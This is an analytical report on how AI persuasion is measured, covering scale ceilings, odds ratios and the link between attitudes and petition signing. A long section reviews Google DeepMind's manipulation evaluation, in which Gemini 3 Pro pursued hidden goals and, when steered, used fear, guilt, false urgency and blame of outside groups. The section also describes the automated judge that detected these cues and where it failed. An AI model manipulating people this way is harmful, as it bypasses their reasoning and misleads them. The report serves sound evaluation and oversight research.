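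The result for knowledge is some evidence that the difference is real. AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information, and people who already know an issue well have less to learn from it. Supporters may likewise have heard most of the arguments for their own side. But knowledgeable people may also hold more extreme opinions, so the ceiling could contribute to this result too.

Other research on political messages suggests that people with different views respond similarly. In 20 survey experiments, Coppock's (2016) dissertation found that people moved towards new information whatever their prior beliefs. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, describe a later book by Coppock as finding shifts of about the same size regardless of starting opinion. If that were also true of conversations with AI, the difference between opponents and supporters would have to come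 mostly from the limits of the scale. But the shifts Coppock found were small, and a ceiling rarely restricts small shifts. The pattern may not hold for a 14-minute conversation that moves people several times as far as a brief message.

Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. AI's overall advantage on this measure was 16.5 percentage points (95% interval 12.9 to 20.1). The ceiling does not explain this advantage among opponents, because they only had to cross the midpoint of the scale, which is far from either end. Some people who start just below the midpoint would cross it after a neutral chat, so AI did not persuade all of the 48%.

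A better test would have the same model argue both for and against each position, with the side chosen at random. A supporter who starts at 85 can rise only 15 points but can fall 85. If supporters move little when the model argues for their view but a lot when it argues against it, the ceiling is a likely cause. Another possible cause is that they have heard the arguments for their own side but not those against it, and ruling that out would require arguments that are new to them on both sides. If supporters move little in both directions, they are harder to persuade.

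### Voters who already have a candidate

The problem is worse in elections, because many voters start near one end of the scale. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

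PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that the model moved support by nearly 4 points on a 0–100 scale in the American experiment. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, notes that the models were better at persuading people who initially opposed a candidate than at mobilising existing supporters. The effects reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs.

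A ceiling and a floor alone can produce this pattern. Suppose an electorate has two equal camps whose true opinions of a candidate average 0 and 100, with a standard deviation of 10 in each camp, so half of each camp answers at the end of the scale. If a conversation raises everyone's true opinion by 10 points, researchers would record average rises of 6.8 points among opponents and 3.2 among supporters, or 5.0 overall. The model would seem more than twice as persuasive among opponents, although it affected both camps equally. The overall effect would also seem half as large as on an issue where nobody started near an end of the scale.

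So the scale could account for much of the difference between the presidential race and the ballot measure. But familiarity could also explain it, since voters had heard about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris for years and presumably knew much less about the legal status of psychedelics. Even in this very divided electorate, a true 10-point shift would be measured as 5 points, not 4.

In the *Peer Review File*, one of the journal's referees raised a related objection, that people with strong views may face a ceiling and that a committed partisan who moves from 100 to 98 hasn't conceded much. The referee asked how many people crossed 50, the midpoint. That count could reveal a few large changes of mind that a small average hides, but it would discard most of the information from strong partisans, few of whom are likely to cross the midpoint after one conversation.

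### Strengthening that the scale had no room for

Ceilings can also hide an effect completely. Political psychologists have long debated whether people who hear arguments against an opinion they care about sometimes become more convinced of it, a reaction called *attitude polarisation*. People with the strongest opinions are the most likely to react this way, but they are already at the top of most scales, so their scores can't rise.

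Velez and Liu ran five experiments on this question. Participants wrote down a political issue they cared deeply about and their position on it. GPT-3 turned each answer into a statement. Participants rated their agreement with the statement from 1 to 7 and, in the first two experiments, their certainty from 0 to 100. GPT-3 also wrote arguments for and against that position, and participants read one side or both.

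In the first experiment, average certainty before the arguments was 97 out of 100, and 71% of participants chose exactly 100. Average certainty could rise by at most 3 points but fall by up to 97, so softening of views was much easier to detect than hardening. Velez and Liu found no hardening. The only clear change was a fall of 0.88 points among people who read a mixture of arguments after being told to focus on their existing beliefs, compared with similar people who read only supporting arguments.

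For the last two experiments, Velez and Liu developed new scales that leave more room at the top. One measures how far people would go for their position, such as whether they would end a friendship over it, and the other measures how confidently they could defend it in public. They also changed the arguments. The fourth experiment used hostile ones that attacked the participant's view, and the fifth compared hostile with milder ones.

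| Experiment | Arguments | Scales | Strength of attitude | Certainty or confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mild | old | no change | no change |
| 2 | mild | old | no change | weaker |
| 3 | mild | old | weaker | no change |
| 4 | hostile | new | stronger | stronger |
| 5, first group | mild | new | no change | weaker |
| 5, second group | hostile | new | stronger | no change |

The table gives the overall result for each experiment. In the fifth experiment, the milder arguments didn't produce strengthening even with the new scales, so the hostility of the arguments mattered. It is harder to judge whether the new scales also mattered, because we don't know what the old ones would have recorded after hostile arguments. But if average certainty had again been 97, the old scales would have had almost no room to record an increase.

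The bottom of the scale can also inflate persuasion scores. Suppose a model argues with people who start at 5, and half become 15 points more favourable while the other half become 15 points more hostile. Average opinion hasn't changed, but the recorded answers rise by 15 points in the first half and fall by only 5 in the second, so the model scores +5. Some of the large effect among initial opponents in the British studies could in principle come from such hidden backlash. Velez and Liu's results suggest that this share would be small if the models argued politely, since milder arguments did not harden people's views even on scales with room to record hardening.

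### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to choose issues on which average opinion is near the middle of the scale, as both research teams led by Hackenburg did at first. But the results may not generalize from questions with moderate support to abortion or a presidential candidate. The ceiling can also affect results even when the average is in the middle. If half the participants start at 5 and half at 95, the mean is 50, but a true rise of 10 points will be recorded as 7.5, because those at 95 can rise only 5 points. The single-message study checked Democrats and Republicans separately to guard against the most obvious version of this problem.

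Researchers can also ask several questions and average the answers, as the British studies did with three. Someone who answers 100, 80 and 70 has an average of 83 and can still move up by 17 points. If the random errors in the three answers are independent, averaging also cuts the standard deviation of the error by about 42%, which reduces regression to the mean. The extra questions take participants more time, and they don't help with people who answer 100 to all of them. For those people, researchers have to write statements that only someone with a very strong opinion would fully endorse, as Velez and Liu did. Such statements may measure something slightly different from agreement with a policy, such as willingness to lose a friend over it.

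A *Tobit model* can correct for ceiling and floor effects after the data are collected. It treats an answer of 100 as "100 or more" and an answer of 0 as "0 or less". For an answer y between 0 and 100, the likelihood is the height at y of a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For an answer of 100, it is the area under the curve above 100, which is 1 − Φ((100 − μ)/σ). Fitting the model means finding the μ and σ that make the observed answers most likely.

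The last row of this section's first table shows why this can work. Before the conversation, 27% of people answer 100, so the end of the scale is 0.6 standard deviations above the true mean. Afterwards, 42% answer 100, so it is 0.2 standard deviations above. The mean has therefore risen by 0.4 standard deviations, or 10 points, which is the true shift rather than the recorded 6.5.

The correction depends heavily on the assumed bell curve. Suppose the conversation leaves the true mean at 85 but raises the standard deviation from 25 to 35. The share answering 100 would grow from 27% to 33%. Someone using only that share and assuming a constant spread would wrongly infer a shift of about 4 points. A full Tobit model also uses the other answers, but it can still give a wrong estimate if the spread changes or if many people choose 100 because it is a round number. It is also debatable whether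 "an opinion of 115" means anything.

*Ordinal models* avoid treating the numbers on the scale as distances. They assume only that a higher answer means more agreement, and estimate a series of thresholds on an underlying scale of opinion:

P(answer ≤ k) = F(t_k − effect)

Here t_k is the threshold between answer k and the next one up, and F is usually a bell curve or a logistic curve. The step from 90 to 100 can be larger than the step from 50 to 60 if few people take it. The model suits scales with 5 or 7 answers particularly well. Its simplest version assumes that persuasion moves everyone by the same amount on the underlying scale. The result is in standard deviations or log odds, which are harder to picture than points. The choice of curve also affects whether sceptics appear easier to persuade than supporters, because that comparison depends on the scale. Neither type of model can recover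 what a particular person at 100 would have answered on a longer scale.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe linear analyses for both conversation studies, which use recorded answers as they are. This is reasonable for comparing models on the same issues, because the ceiling affects all of them and a point is easy to understand. It is less suitable for deciding who is most persuadable.

For that question, a separate effect for each level of starting attitude is again the most informative result, because it shows whether the effect drops only near 100, as it would with a hard ceiling, or declines steadily from the middle of the scale. Estimating these effects requires a much larger sample. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 18 after adjustment, the average effect has a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 points. Dividing both groups into fifths by starting attitude raises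 the margin to about 5 points in each fifth, so distinguishing an effect of 15 points among opponents from one of 12 in the middle would take several thousand people per model.

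## Google DeepMind's manipulation test: flipped and strengthened beliefs

Google DeepMind separates opponents from supporters before calculating a score. An opponent counts as persuaded only after crossing the midpoint of the scale, and a supporter only after moving much closer to the end. Its researchers applied this method to Gemini 3 Pro in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, published in March 2026. The company uses similar experiments to judge whether a new model is dangerously manipulative, so the choice of score can affect a safety decision.

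### Nine experiments with a hidden goal

The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering three subjects each in the United States (3,749 participants), the UK (3,590) and India (2,762). In the public policy experiments, participants rated their support for a proposal, such as a national minimum wage in India, from 0 to 100. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they rated their preference between two invented supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects.

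The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. Two groups chatted for at least five rounds with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as turning the participant against the policy. With *explicit steering*, the researchers also instructed the model to use particular manipulative tactics. With *non-explicit steering*, they didn't instruct it to use such tactics, and they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The third group read information cards for comparison. Afterwards everyone gave a second rating and had a chance to act on their view, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

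The two kinds of steering represent two dangers. Someone might deliberately build a manipulative chatbot, or might give a model an innocent-looking instruction to pursue a goal and get manipulation as a side effect. The researchers define manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines a person's ability to reason. They used human participants because manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind, and they kept the stakes low because causing real harm would be unethical. They also wanted to study topics beyond politics and people beyond the Western participants who had dominated earlier experiments.

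### Who can flip and who can strengthen

Each participant can count towards only one of the two belief scores. People who start on the side opposite the model's goal can only count towards *belief flip*, which requires crossing 50. People who start on the model's side, or at exactly 50, can only count towards *belief strengthening*.

The main text describes strengthening as a move towards a stronger belief in the same direction, which suggests that any such movement counts. The appendix sets a stricter rule, under which the person must gain at least half of their headroom, the distance between their first rating and the end of the scale. The table applies both rules to people who hear arguments for a policy.

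| First rating | Second rating | Change in points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 51 | +2 | flip |
| 5 | 45 | +40 | no flip |
| 50 | 70 | +20 | no strengthening |
| 60 | 79 | +19 | no strengthening |
| 60 | 80 | +20 | strengthening |
| 98 | 99 | +1 | strengthening |
| 60 | 20 | −40 | no strengthening |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | no strengthening |

The largest upward move in the table, from 5 to 45, does not count as a success, but moves of one and two points do. A model that moved every opponent from 5 to 45 would have an average shift of 40 points and a flip rate of zero.

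The person who falls from 60 to 20 has turned against the policy but gets the same score as someone who didn't move. A model that provoked strong resistance in some supporters could therefore still score well on strengthening.

If the word "moving" in the rule is taken literally, someone who starts at 100 can't be counted as strengthened, because their rating can't go any higher. But a program that checked only whether the second rating was at or beyond the halfway point would count a person who stayed at 100 as strengthened.

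The flip rule also differs slightly between topics. In the policy experiments a participant has to end beyond 50, while in the health experiments reaching exactly 50 is enough. A move from 40 to 50 therefore counts as a flip on a supplement but not on a policy.

The rules have some advantages. Crossing the midpoint is easy to understand, and it is what matters if the person will eventually vote yes or no. Separating the two sides also prevents a large effect on opponents from hiding a small one on supporters. Because participants gave their first rating before they encountered the model or the cards, comparing the randomly assigned groups within each side is still fair.

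### Three scores from the same counts

The researchers report results as odds ratios, with the card readers as the comparison group. The largest odds ratio comes from the finance experiments, where people who already favoured one fund either talked to an explicitly steered model or read cards that promoted the same fund. Their belief counted as strengthened if they moved at least half of their remaining money into that fund.

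| | Strengthened | Did not strengthen | Share strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly steered model | 316 | 328 | 49.1% |
| Information cards | 99 | 489 | 16.8% |

These four counts give three quite different numbers:

- difference: 49.1 − 16.8 = 32.2 percentage points (before rounding the shares)
- ratio of proportions: 49.1 / 16.8 = 2.9
- odds ratio: (316 / 328) / (99 / 489) = 4.76

The model therefore made strengthening about three times as likely, not almost five times.

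The odds ratio also depends on how common the outcome is among people who read the cards. In the same experiments, the explicitly steered model flipped 65.1% of the people who started on the other side, and the cards flipped 35.2%. The difference of 30.0 points is almost as large as for strengthening, but the ratio of proportions falls to 1.9 and the odds ratio to 3.44. Someone who looked only at the odds ratios would conclude that the model was considerably better at strengthening preferences than at flipping them.

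### The cards argue for a side too

The cards each participant saw all favoured one side. In the policy experiments, participants had to read six cards, all for the proposal or all against it, which the researchers presented as summaries of top search results. In finance, participants saw three points in favour of one fund and three against the other, written in the style of stock analysts. In health, they saw three favourable reviews of one supplement and three critical reviews of the other, supposedly from a focus group. The researchers designed the cards to resemble how people ordinarily look things up.

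The score therefore measures what a conversation with the model adds to one-sided reading. In the policy experiments, 31.5% of opponents crossed the midpoint after reading the cards and about 49% did after talking with the explicitly steered model, which gives an odds ratio of 2.10. No group chatted about a neutral topic, but suppose one had, and 15% of its opponents (an invented figure) had crossed the midpoint. Compared with that group, the same 49% would give an odds ratio of about 5.5.

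One-sided text can account for much of a conversation's effect. In the British study of 707 political issues, a written message from GPT-4o had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. Anyone who used the message as the comparison condition would have measured only the remaining third.

Cards are a sensible baseline for testing whether a propagandist gains anything by replacing leaflets with a chatbot, while a neutral chat is better for measuring how far the chatbot moves people who would otherwise have heard no argument. But we can infer little about the odds ratio in one design from the odds ratio in the other. Better-written cards would also lower the score even if the model stayed the same.

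### Finance, policy and health

This table gives the share of eligible people in each group who strengthened or flipped, combining the three countries.

| | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering | Odds ratio, non-explicit | Odds ratio, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened, policy | 46.8% | 55.1% | 56.2% | 1.39 | 1.46 |
| Strengthened, finance | 16.8% | 41.7% | 49.1% | 3.53 | 4.76 |
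| Strengthened, health | 57.7% | 50.0% | 58.7% | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| Flipped, policy | 31.5% | 45.7% | about 49% | 1.83 | 2.10 |
| Flipped, finance | 35.2% | 62.3% | 65.1% | 3.05 | 3.44 |
| Flipped, health | 46.3% | 40.7% | 55.1% | 0.79 | 1.42 |

The researchers conclude that manipulation was most effective in finance, less so in policy and least effective in health. For strengthening with explicit steering, the odds ratios fit this order, but the shares of people who strengthened their beliefs are in the opposite order, with 58.7% in health, 56.2% in policy and 49.1% in finance. Finance has the highest odds ratio because so few people strengthened their beliefs after reading the finance cards. If that share had been as large as it was for the policy cards, the finance odds ratio would have been 1.09 instead of 4.76.

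The figure for the finance cards may be low because the cards were poor, in which case almost any competent persuader would have beaten them. Or people may be reluctant to put more money into a fund they already favour, in which case the model did something difficult. A neutral-chat group would help distinguish these explanations by showing how often people strengthened their beliefs without any argument. The researchers suggest a third possibility, that a conversation helped participants understand the technical details better than the cards could. The evidence for flips is clearer, since finance has both the highest odds ratios and the highest shares.

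In the health domain, the model with non-explicit steering strengthened preferences in 50.0% of the people whose preferences could strengthen, compared with 57.7% for the cards. The difference was statistically significant, but it doesn't mean that the model weakened people's preferences. The model also flipped fewer people than the cards did, though that difference could be due to chance. With explicit steering, the model flipped more people than the cards did and strengthened preferences about as often.

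The researchers offer two explanations. Reviews from a focus group may be more convincing than analysts' opinions or search results, and the model's safety training on health topics may have made it dull to talk to. Participants' ratings fit the second explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants who talked to the non-explicitly steered model rated its knowledge at 2.8 in health, 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy. They also found it more repetitive in health.

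The effects on actions were smaller. In finance, 62.3% of the explicitly steered group invested part of a real bonus in their chosen strategy, compared with 52.1% of the group that read cards. In health, neither kind of steering significantly increased the share who paid for a trial of the supplement or asked to consult an adviser.

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed significantly from each other in 5 of 12. These tests combine the card readers with the people who talked with the model, so they show that some populations change their answers or take the offered actions more often than others, but not that the model's advantage over the cards varied by country. The policies also differed between countries, and included farm subsidies in India and high-speed rail in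 the UK.

### More manipulation without more success

The belief scores count every change of mind, whether honest arguments or manipulation caused it, so the researchers call them measures of persuasive efficacy. They measured manipulation separately as *propensity*, the share of the model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues. The cues include appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency, and blaming or maligning an outside group. A second language model checked every reply from the policy experiments for these cues.

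It found manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and 8.8% with non-explicit steering, yet the two versions of the model had almost the same effect on policy opinions. The explicitly steered version strengthened the views of 56.2% of supporters and flipped about 49% of opponents, compared with 55.1% and 45.7% for the other version. Neither difference is statistically significant. The difference among supporters has a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so manipulation could still make the model modestly more persuasive, but more than tripling the share of manipulative replies did not come close to tripling persuasion.

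Explicit steering did produce significantly more strengthening in finance, and more strengthening and more flips in health. The researchers didn't count manipulative cues in those experiments because they had checked the automated judge only on policy conversations. The extra success could have come from the manipulative tactics. In health, the longer instructions might instead have made the model livelier, since participants rated the explicitly steered version as more knowledgeable and engaging.

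The researchers also found that, in policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the model's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it had maligned an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations don't establish that appeals to fear or guilt backfire, because the model may have used them when a participant was already resisting. The researchers did not correct the results for the large number of correlations they tested.

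Mistakes by the automated judge could also hide a real connection between manipulation and success. On clear examples, the judge agreed with experts about 95% of the time. On a set of harder cases, mostly replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. Experts agreed only weakly with the judge on such cases, and they agreed even less with laypeople, so part of the problem is that people disagree about what counts as a manipulative reply.

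### The threshold for a dangerous model

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks its safety policy covers. The April 2026 version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), defines a *critical capability level* for this risk. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", to an extent that would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the level exploratory and expects it may change substantially. It also sets an *alert threshold*, meant to warn that a model might reach the critical level before the next assessment.

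Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the policy. In an experiment with 610 people in the UK, 421 talked with a model instructed to persuade them and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both beat the cards on most measures and did not differ significantly from each other. The results did not come near the alert threshold, and Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level.

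Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported a single headline figure for the next model, a highest odds ratio of "3.6x" on belief change. This was the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold. Neither document's account of manipulation gives that threshold.

An odds ratio of 3.6 can describe very different effects, depending on how many people change their minds after reading the cards:

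| Changed after cards | Changed after the model | Difference in percentage points | Ratio of proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.9% | 10.9 | 3.2 |
| 17% | 42.4% | 25.4 | 2.5 |
| 35% | 66.0% | 31.0 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 78.3% | 28.3 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 97.0% | 7.0 | 1.1 |

Two models with the same highest odds ratio may therefore differ a great deal in how many extra people they persuade, especially if one model's highest ratio is for flipped beliefs and the other's is for strengthened beliefs. The highest odds ratio is also imprecise. In an experiment the size of the British one, if half the participants started on the opposing side and a third of the card readers flipped, an odds ratio of 3.6 would have a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 6. Because the reported ratio is the highest of several such estimates, chance has probably inflated it.

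The result also depends on the subject. In the March 2026 study, Gemini 3 Pro's highest odds ratio on belief was 2.10 in policy, 4.76 in finance and 1.42 in health. With a hypothetical alert threshold of 4, the model would trigger an alert in finance but not in policy or health.

The comparison with the older model depends less on the formula, because both models were given the same task and cards. But the experiment was too small to show that they were equally persuasive. If between 100 and 200 opponents talked with each model, it could easily have missed a difference of about 10 percentage points in the flip rate.

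Whether the model is far from dangerous depends much more on the choices behind the score. The same responses could have produced a much higher odds ratio if they had been compared with a neutral chat instead of cards. The threshold for that design would presumably have been higher too, but nobody outside the company can check this without knowing the actual threshold. Google DeepMind does have a reason to use cards, since the policy defines additional harm relative to a world without generative AI, where people would still read one-sided articles and leaflets. Cards are a reasonable stand-in for those, though many people in such a world would have read nothing on the topic.

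Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when it was told to persuade and when its only task was to help the user decide, so a count of cues would have been less reassuring. Google DeepMind based its conclusion mainly on the odds ratios because the critical level concerns what a model can achieve when someone misuses it. It saw no evidence that the extra cues made the model more effective.

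No formula converts an odds ratio into harm on a severe scale. When a model reaches an alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level. If they judge that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, Google DeepMind may raise the threshold instead of adding safeguards. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a later generation than Gemini 3 Pro.

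In the March study, the researchers acknowledge that an online experiment without real harm differs from real manipulation. They tested only one-to-one text conversations, not voice or video, effects on whole groups, or highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people. They also didn't test the model's ability to write propaganda for other people to spread, so a low score in these experiments is weak evidence about its use in an influence campaign.

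## Petitions and donations: when opinions and actions rank persuaders differently

In Google DeepMind's manipulation test, the model changed participants' actions less than their beliefs. A developer can rank models by opinion change alone if the model that changes opinions most also gets the most people to act, but two British experiments published in April 2026 found no evidence of such a link.

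### Asking for a real signature

The researchers collected 8,000 responses in September 2025 for the first experiment and 9,950 in March 2026 for the second. Some people took part more than once, so the 17,950 responses came from 14,779 people. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight political issues, each tied to a real petition. For example, the Electoral Reform Society wanted seats in parliament to match how people vote, and the civil liberties group Liberty opposed facial recognition.

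Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it from 1 to 7. They then exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model and gave both ratings again. The model was instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth of participants had a neutral chat instead, on a topic such as recycling or antibiotics. Finally, everyone could sign the petition in a pop-up window by entering their name and email address, which went to the petition's website.

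In the first experiment, participants could also donate part of a bonus worth 50p to £4. They could earn up to £3 more for the organisation through a repetitive clicking task that paid 3p a click. In the second experiment, participants chose whether 25p went to the organisation, to the charity evaluator GiveWell or to neither.

Compared with the neutral chat, persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second experiment also used prompts designed to produce action, replaced two of the eight issues, and kept only two of the five models, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, so the larger effect doesn't show that newer models are better at getting people to sign.

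### Two rankings that didn't match

The first experiment combined five models with three kinds of persuasive prompt. One kind supplied information about the petition, another about the organisation, and the third was drawn at random from a pool of 200 prompts. Across the 15 resulting conditions, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05, so the first was almost useless for predicting the second.

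The second experiment compared eight strategies. Five worked on motivation:

- stirring up empathy and outrage
- making a concrete plan for when and how to act
- describing the participant as someone who acts on their values
- asking for a series of growing commitments
- getting the participant to imagine regretting inaction

Two more strategies supplied information, one about the issue and the other about what a single action achieves. The last strategy gave the model descriptions of all the others and let it choose. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing was 0.18. The researchers planned this analysis in advance, whereas the one in the first experiment was exploratory.

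Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but it had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points. The combined strategy had the largest, at 23.7. The 7.5-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even though it compares the best of eight strategies with the worst. If all eight were equally effective, with roughly 990 people per strategy, the gap between best and worst would exceed about 6.8 points less than 5% of the time. This contrast is better evidence of a mismatch between attitudes and signing than either correlation.

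A correlation across conditions also differs from a correlation across people. People who became keener on a petition may well have been more likely to sign it, even if the strategies that made people keenest on average didn't produce the most signatures.

### Who changed their opinion and who signed

Attitudes rose mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who did. This is enough to make the two rankings differ. In the following invented example, half the participants are supporters:

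| | Information about the issue | Making a plan to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in support among non-supporters, in scale points | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Rise in support among supporters | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Average rise in support** | **0.7** | **0.3** |
| Extra signatures per 100 non-supporters | 6 | 4 |
| Extra signatures per 100 supporters | 16 | 30 |
| **Extra signatures per 100 people** | **11** | **17** |

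Information changes attitudes more than planning does because it persuades people who were unconvinced, but planning produces more signatures because it helps people who were already convinced act on their opinion.

The researchers checked whether a ceiling effect explained the difference between supporters and non-supporters, and concluded that it did not. This is convincing for signing, because a limit on the attitude scale can't make supporters sign more often. It is less convincing for attitudes, because supporters in the first experiment had answered 6 or 7 on the seven-point scale and could rise by one point at most. The non-supporters also included people who had answered 5 and so already leaned towards the petition.

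A ceiling alone wouldn't necessarily change the order of the strategies, but it could weaken the correlation. If half the participants can barely move, the strategies differ less in average attitude, and sampling error makes up more of the variation. Researchers could test this by calculating both effects only among people whose starting opinions left plenty of room to move. If the correlation were much higher in that group, the ceiling would be a likely cause of the mismatch.

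How much a model's effect on signing differs between supporters and non-supporters also depends on the formula, because the two groups start at different levels. If 5% of non-supporters and 40% of supporters sign after a neutral chat, a model that multiplies the odds of signing by 2.25 in both groups adds 5.6 percentage points among non-supporters and 20 among supporters. A campaign that wants signatures would still gain more per chat by talking to supporters.

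### How noise can hide a correlation

Both correlations are imprecise because they are estimated from few conditions, 15 in the first experiment and eight in the second. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment's correlation of 0.05, and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second's 0.18. Both intervals include zero and extend to fairly strong correlations in either direction.

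Noise in the individual effects creates another problem. Each measured effect is a true effect plus a sampling error, which depends on who happened to be in that condition. If the errors in attitudes and signing are independent, they make both sets of results more spread out without making them vary together. The correlation therefore moves towards zero:

recorded correlation = ρ × √(R_a × R_s)

Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects, and R_a and R_s are the *reliabilities* of the attitude and signing effects. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) defines reliability as the share of observed variance that comes from true differences rather than sampling error.

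The gap between the best and worst strategies can be used to estimate the reliability R_s. In the second experiment, the sampling error in each strategy's signing rate has a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points. If all eight strategies had the same true effect, the gap would therefore average at most 4.5 points. The observed gap of 7.5 points suggests that R_s is around 0.6, although the range of eight numbers is a crude guide. The first experiment had only about 430 people per condition, so its R_s would be around 0.4 if its true effects varied by the same amount.

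Suppose that the attitude effects have a reliability of 0.6 and that the true correlation in the first experiment is 0.5. The expected recorded correlation is then 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.25. With 15 conditions, a result of 0.05 or lower would occur about a quarter of the time. Even with a true correlation of 0.8, it would occur about a tenth of the time. The experiment therefore gives some evidence against a very strong relationship, but it can't distinguish a moderate one from none.

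### Noise can also create a correlation

The formula assumes that the errors in the two effects are independent, but the same participants rated the petition and decided whether to sign it. If a condition happened to get many people who were easy to persuade, both of its estimated effects would be too large. This shared error raises the recorded correlation.

Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) describe both problems in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*. Independent noise makes a relationship look weaker but keeps its direction, while shared noise can distort it in either direction. In their example, people who click more on a website may also buy more, yet making headlines more like clickbait can raise clicks and lower purchases. Small experiments could then suggest that raising clicks raises purchases, because the noise reflects differences between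 people rather than the effects of the change.

Netflix, where Bibaut and several of his co-authors worked, had this problem with a short-term and a long-term measure of its service. Across 96 comparisons, the line relating effects on the two measures was about 50% steeper when each experiment was cut to one million users than when it had 15 million.

With shared error, the formula gains a second term:

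recorded correlation = ρ × √(R_a × R_s) + c × √((1 − R_a) × (1 − R_s))

Here, c is the correlation between the two sampling errors. If c is 0.2 in the example above, the second term adds about 0.1, and the expected correlation rises from 0.25 to 0.34. A correlation of 0.05 or lower would then occur about one time in seven instead of one in four. So if c is positive, shared error makes it somewhat harder to attribute the low correlation to noise.

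Provenzano removes the shared error by randomly splitting the people in each condition into two halves, then comparing the attitude effect in one half with the signing effect in the other. No participant contributes to both numbers, so the two effects' errors are independent. The petition researchers have published their data, so anyone could try this. But each half would contain only about 215 people per condition in the first experiment, and the method doesn't create more conditions.

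More conditions would help, but even hundreds may not be enough. Provenzano studied an archive of 262 experiments in which only about 10% of the variance in the main outcome came from true effects. A few experiments also dominated the results. For a typical candidate measure, the archive provided only as much information as about ten equally informative experiments.

### A climate study with more people per condition

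A study that didn't involve AI reduced the noise by recruiting far more people. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a literary text, roughly 5,000 people per group. Participants then answered questions about climate change and could do a tedious number-checking task to fund the planting of real trees.

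| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change, 0–100 | making climate change feel closer | +2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies, 0–100 | writing a letter to someone in a future generation | +2.6 points |
| Willingness to share information online | provoking negative emotions | +12.1 percentage points |
| Planting trees | none | no increase |

The interventions that came first on belief, policy support and sharing all seemed to reduce tree planting, the only action that took much effort. Someone who had chosen an intervention by any of those three outcomes would have picked one that did worse than the literary text on tree planting.

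But part of this conflict may come from the study design. The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and participants may have had limited time for the whole survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each intervention took, five other interventions increased tree planting, although some of the negative effects remained. Time is probably less of a problem for the petitions, because the comparison group also had a conversation and signing takes much less effort than checking numbers. Time could matter more for the clicking task in the first petition experiment.

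The climate study also had a ceiling effect on belief, which averaged 85.7 out of 100 without an intervention.

### What a test of attitudes can miss

A test that measures only attitudes can still show whether a model persuades people at all. Persuasive conversations raised both support and petition signing on average, so either measure would distinguish them from a neutral chat. Large differences between persuaders may also appear on both measures. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI outperformed canvassers on donations as well as opinions, raising giving by 21.3 points of a £1 bonus compared with 6.6 for canvassers.

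Developers usually want to rank models that are all fairly persuasive, which is harder. The petition experiments provide little evidence on this, because the first compared only five models and the second only four. A correlation of exactly 0.05 across five models would have a 95% interval from −0.87 to 0.89. The difference between strategies is better established. A developer who tested a model only with the prompt that changes attitudes most could underestimate how many people the same model can get to act.

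Attitude scores are least informative about people who already agree completely. Someone who answers 7 out of 7 cannot score any higher, but may not have signed, donated or voted. Suppose half of these supporters would sign a petition after a neutral chat. A model that got the other half to sign as well would still score zero on attitude change in this group.

Some remedies for ceiling effects make this problem worse. Recruiting only uncertain people, or dropping participants with extreme starting attitudes, excludes the supporters who accounted for most of the petition conversations' effect on signing. To test mobilisation, researchers need to include these supporters and measure what they do.

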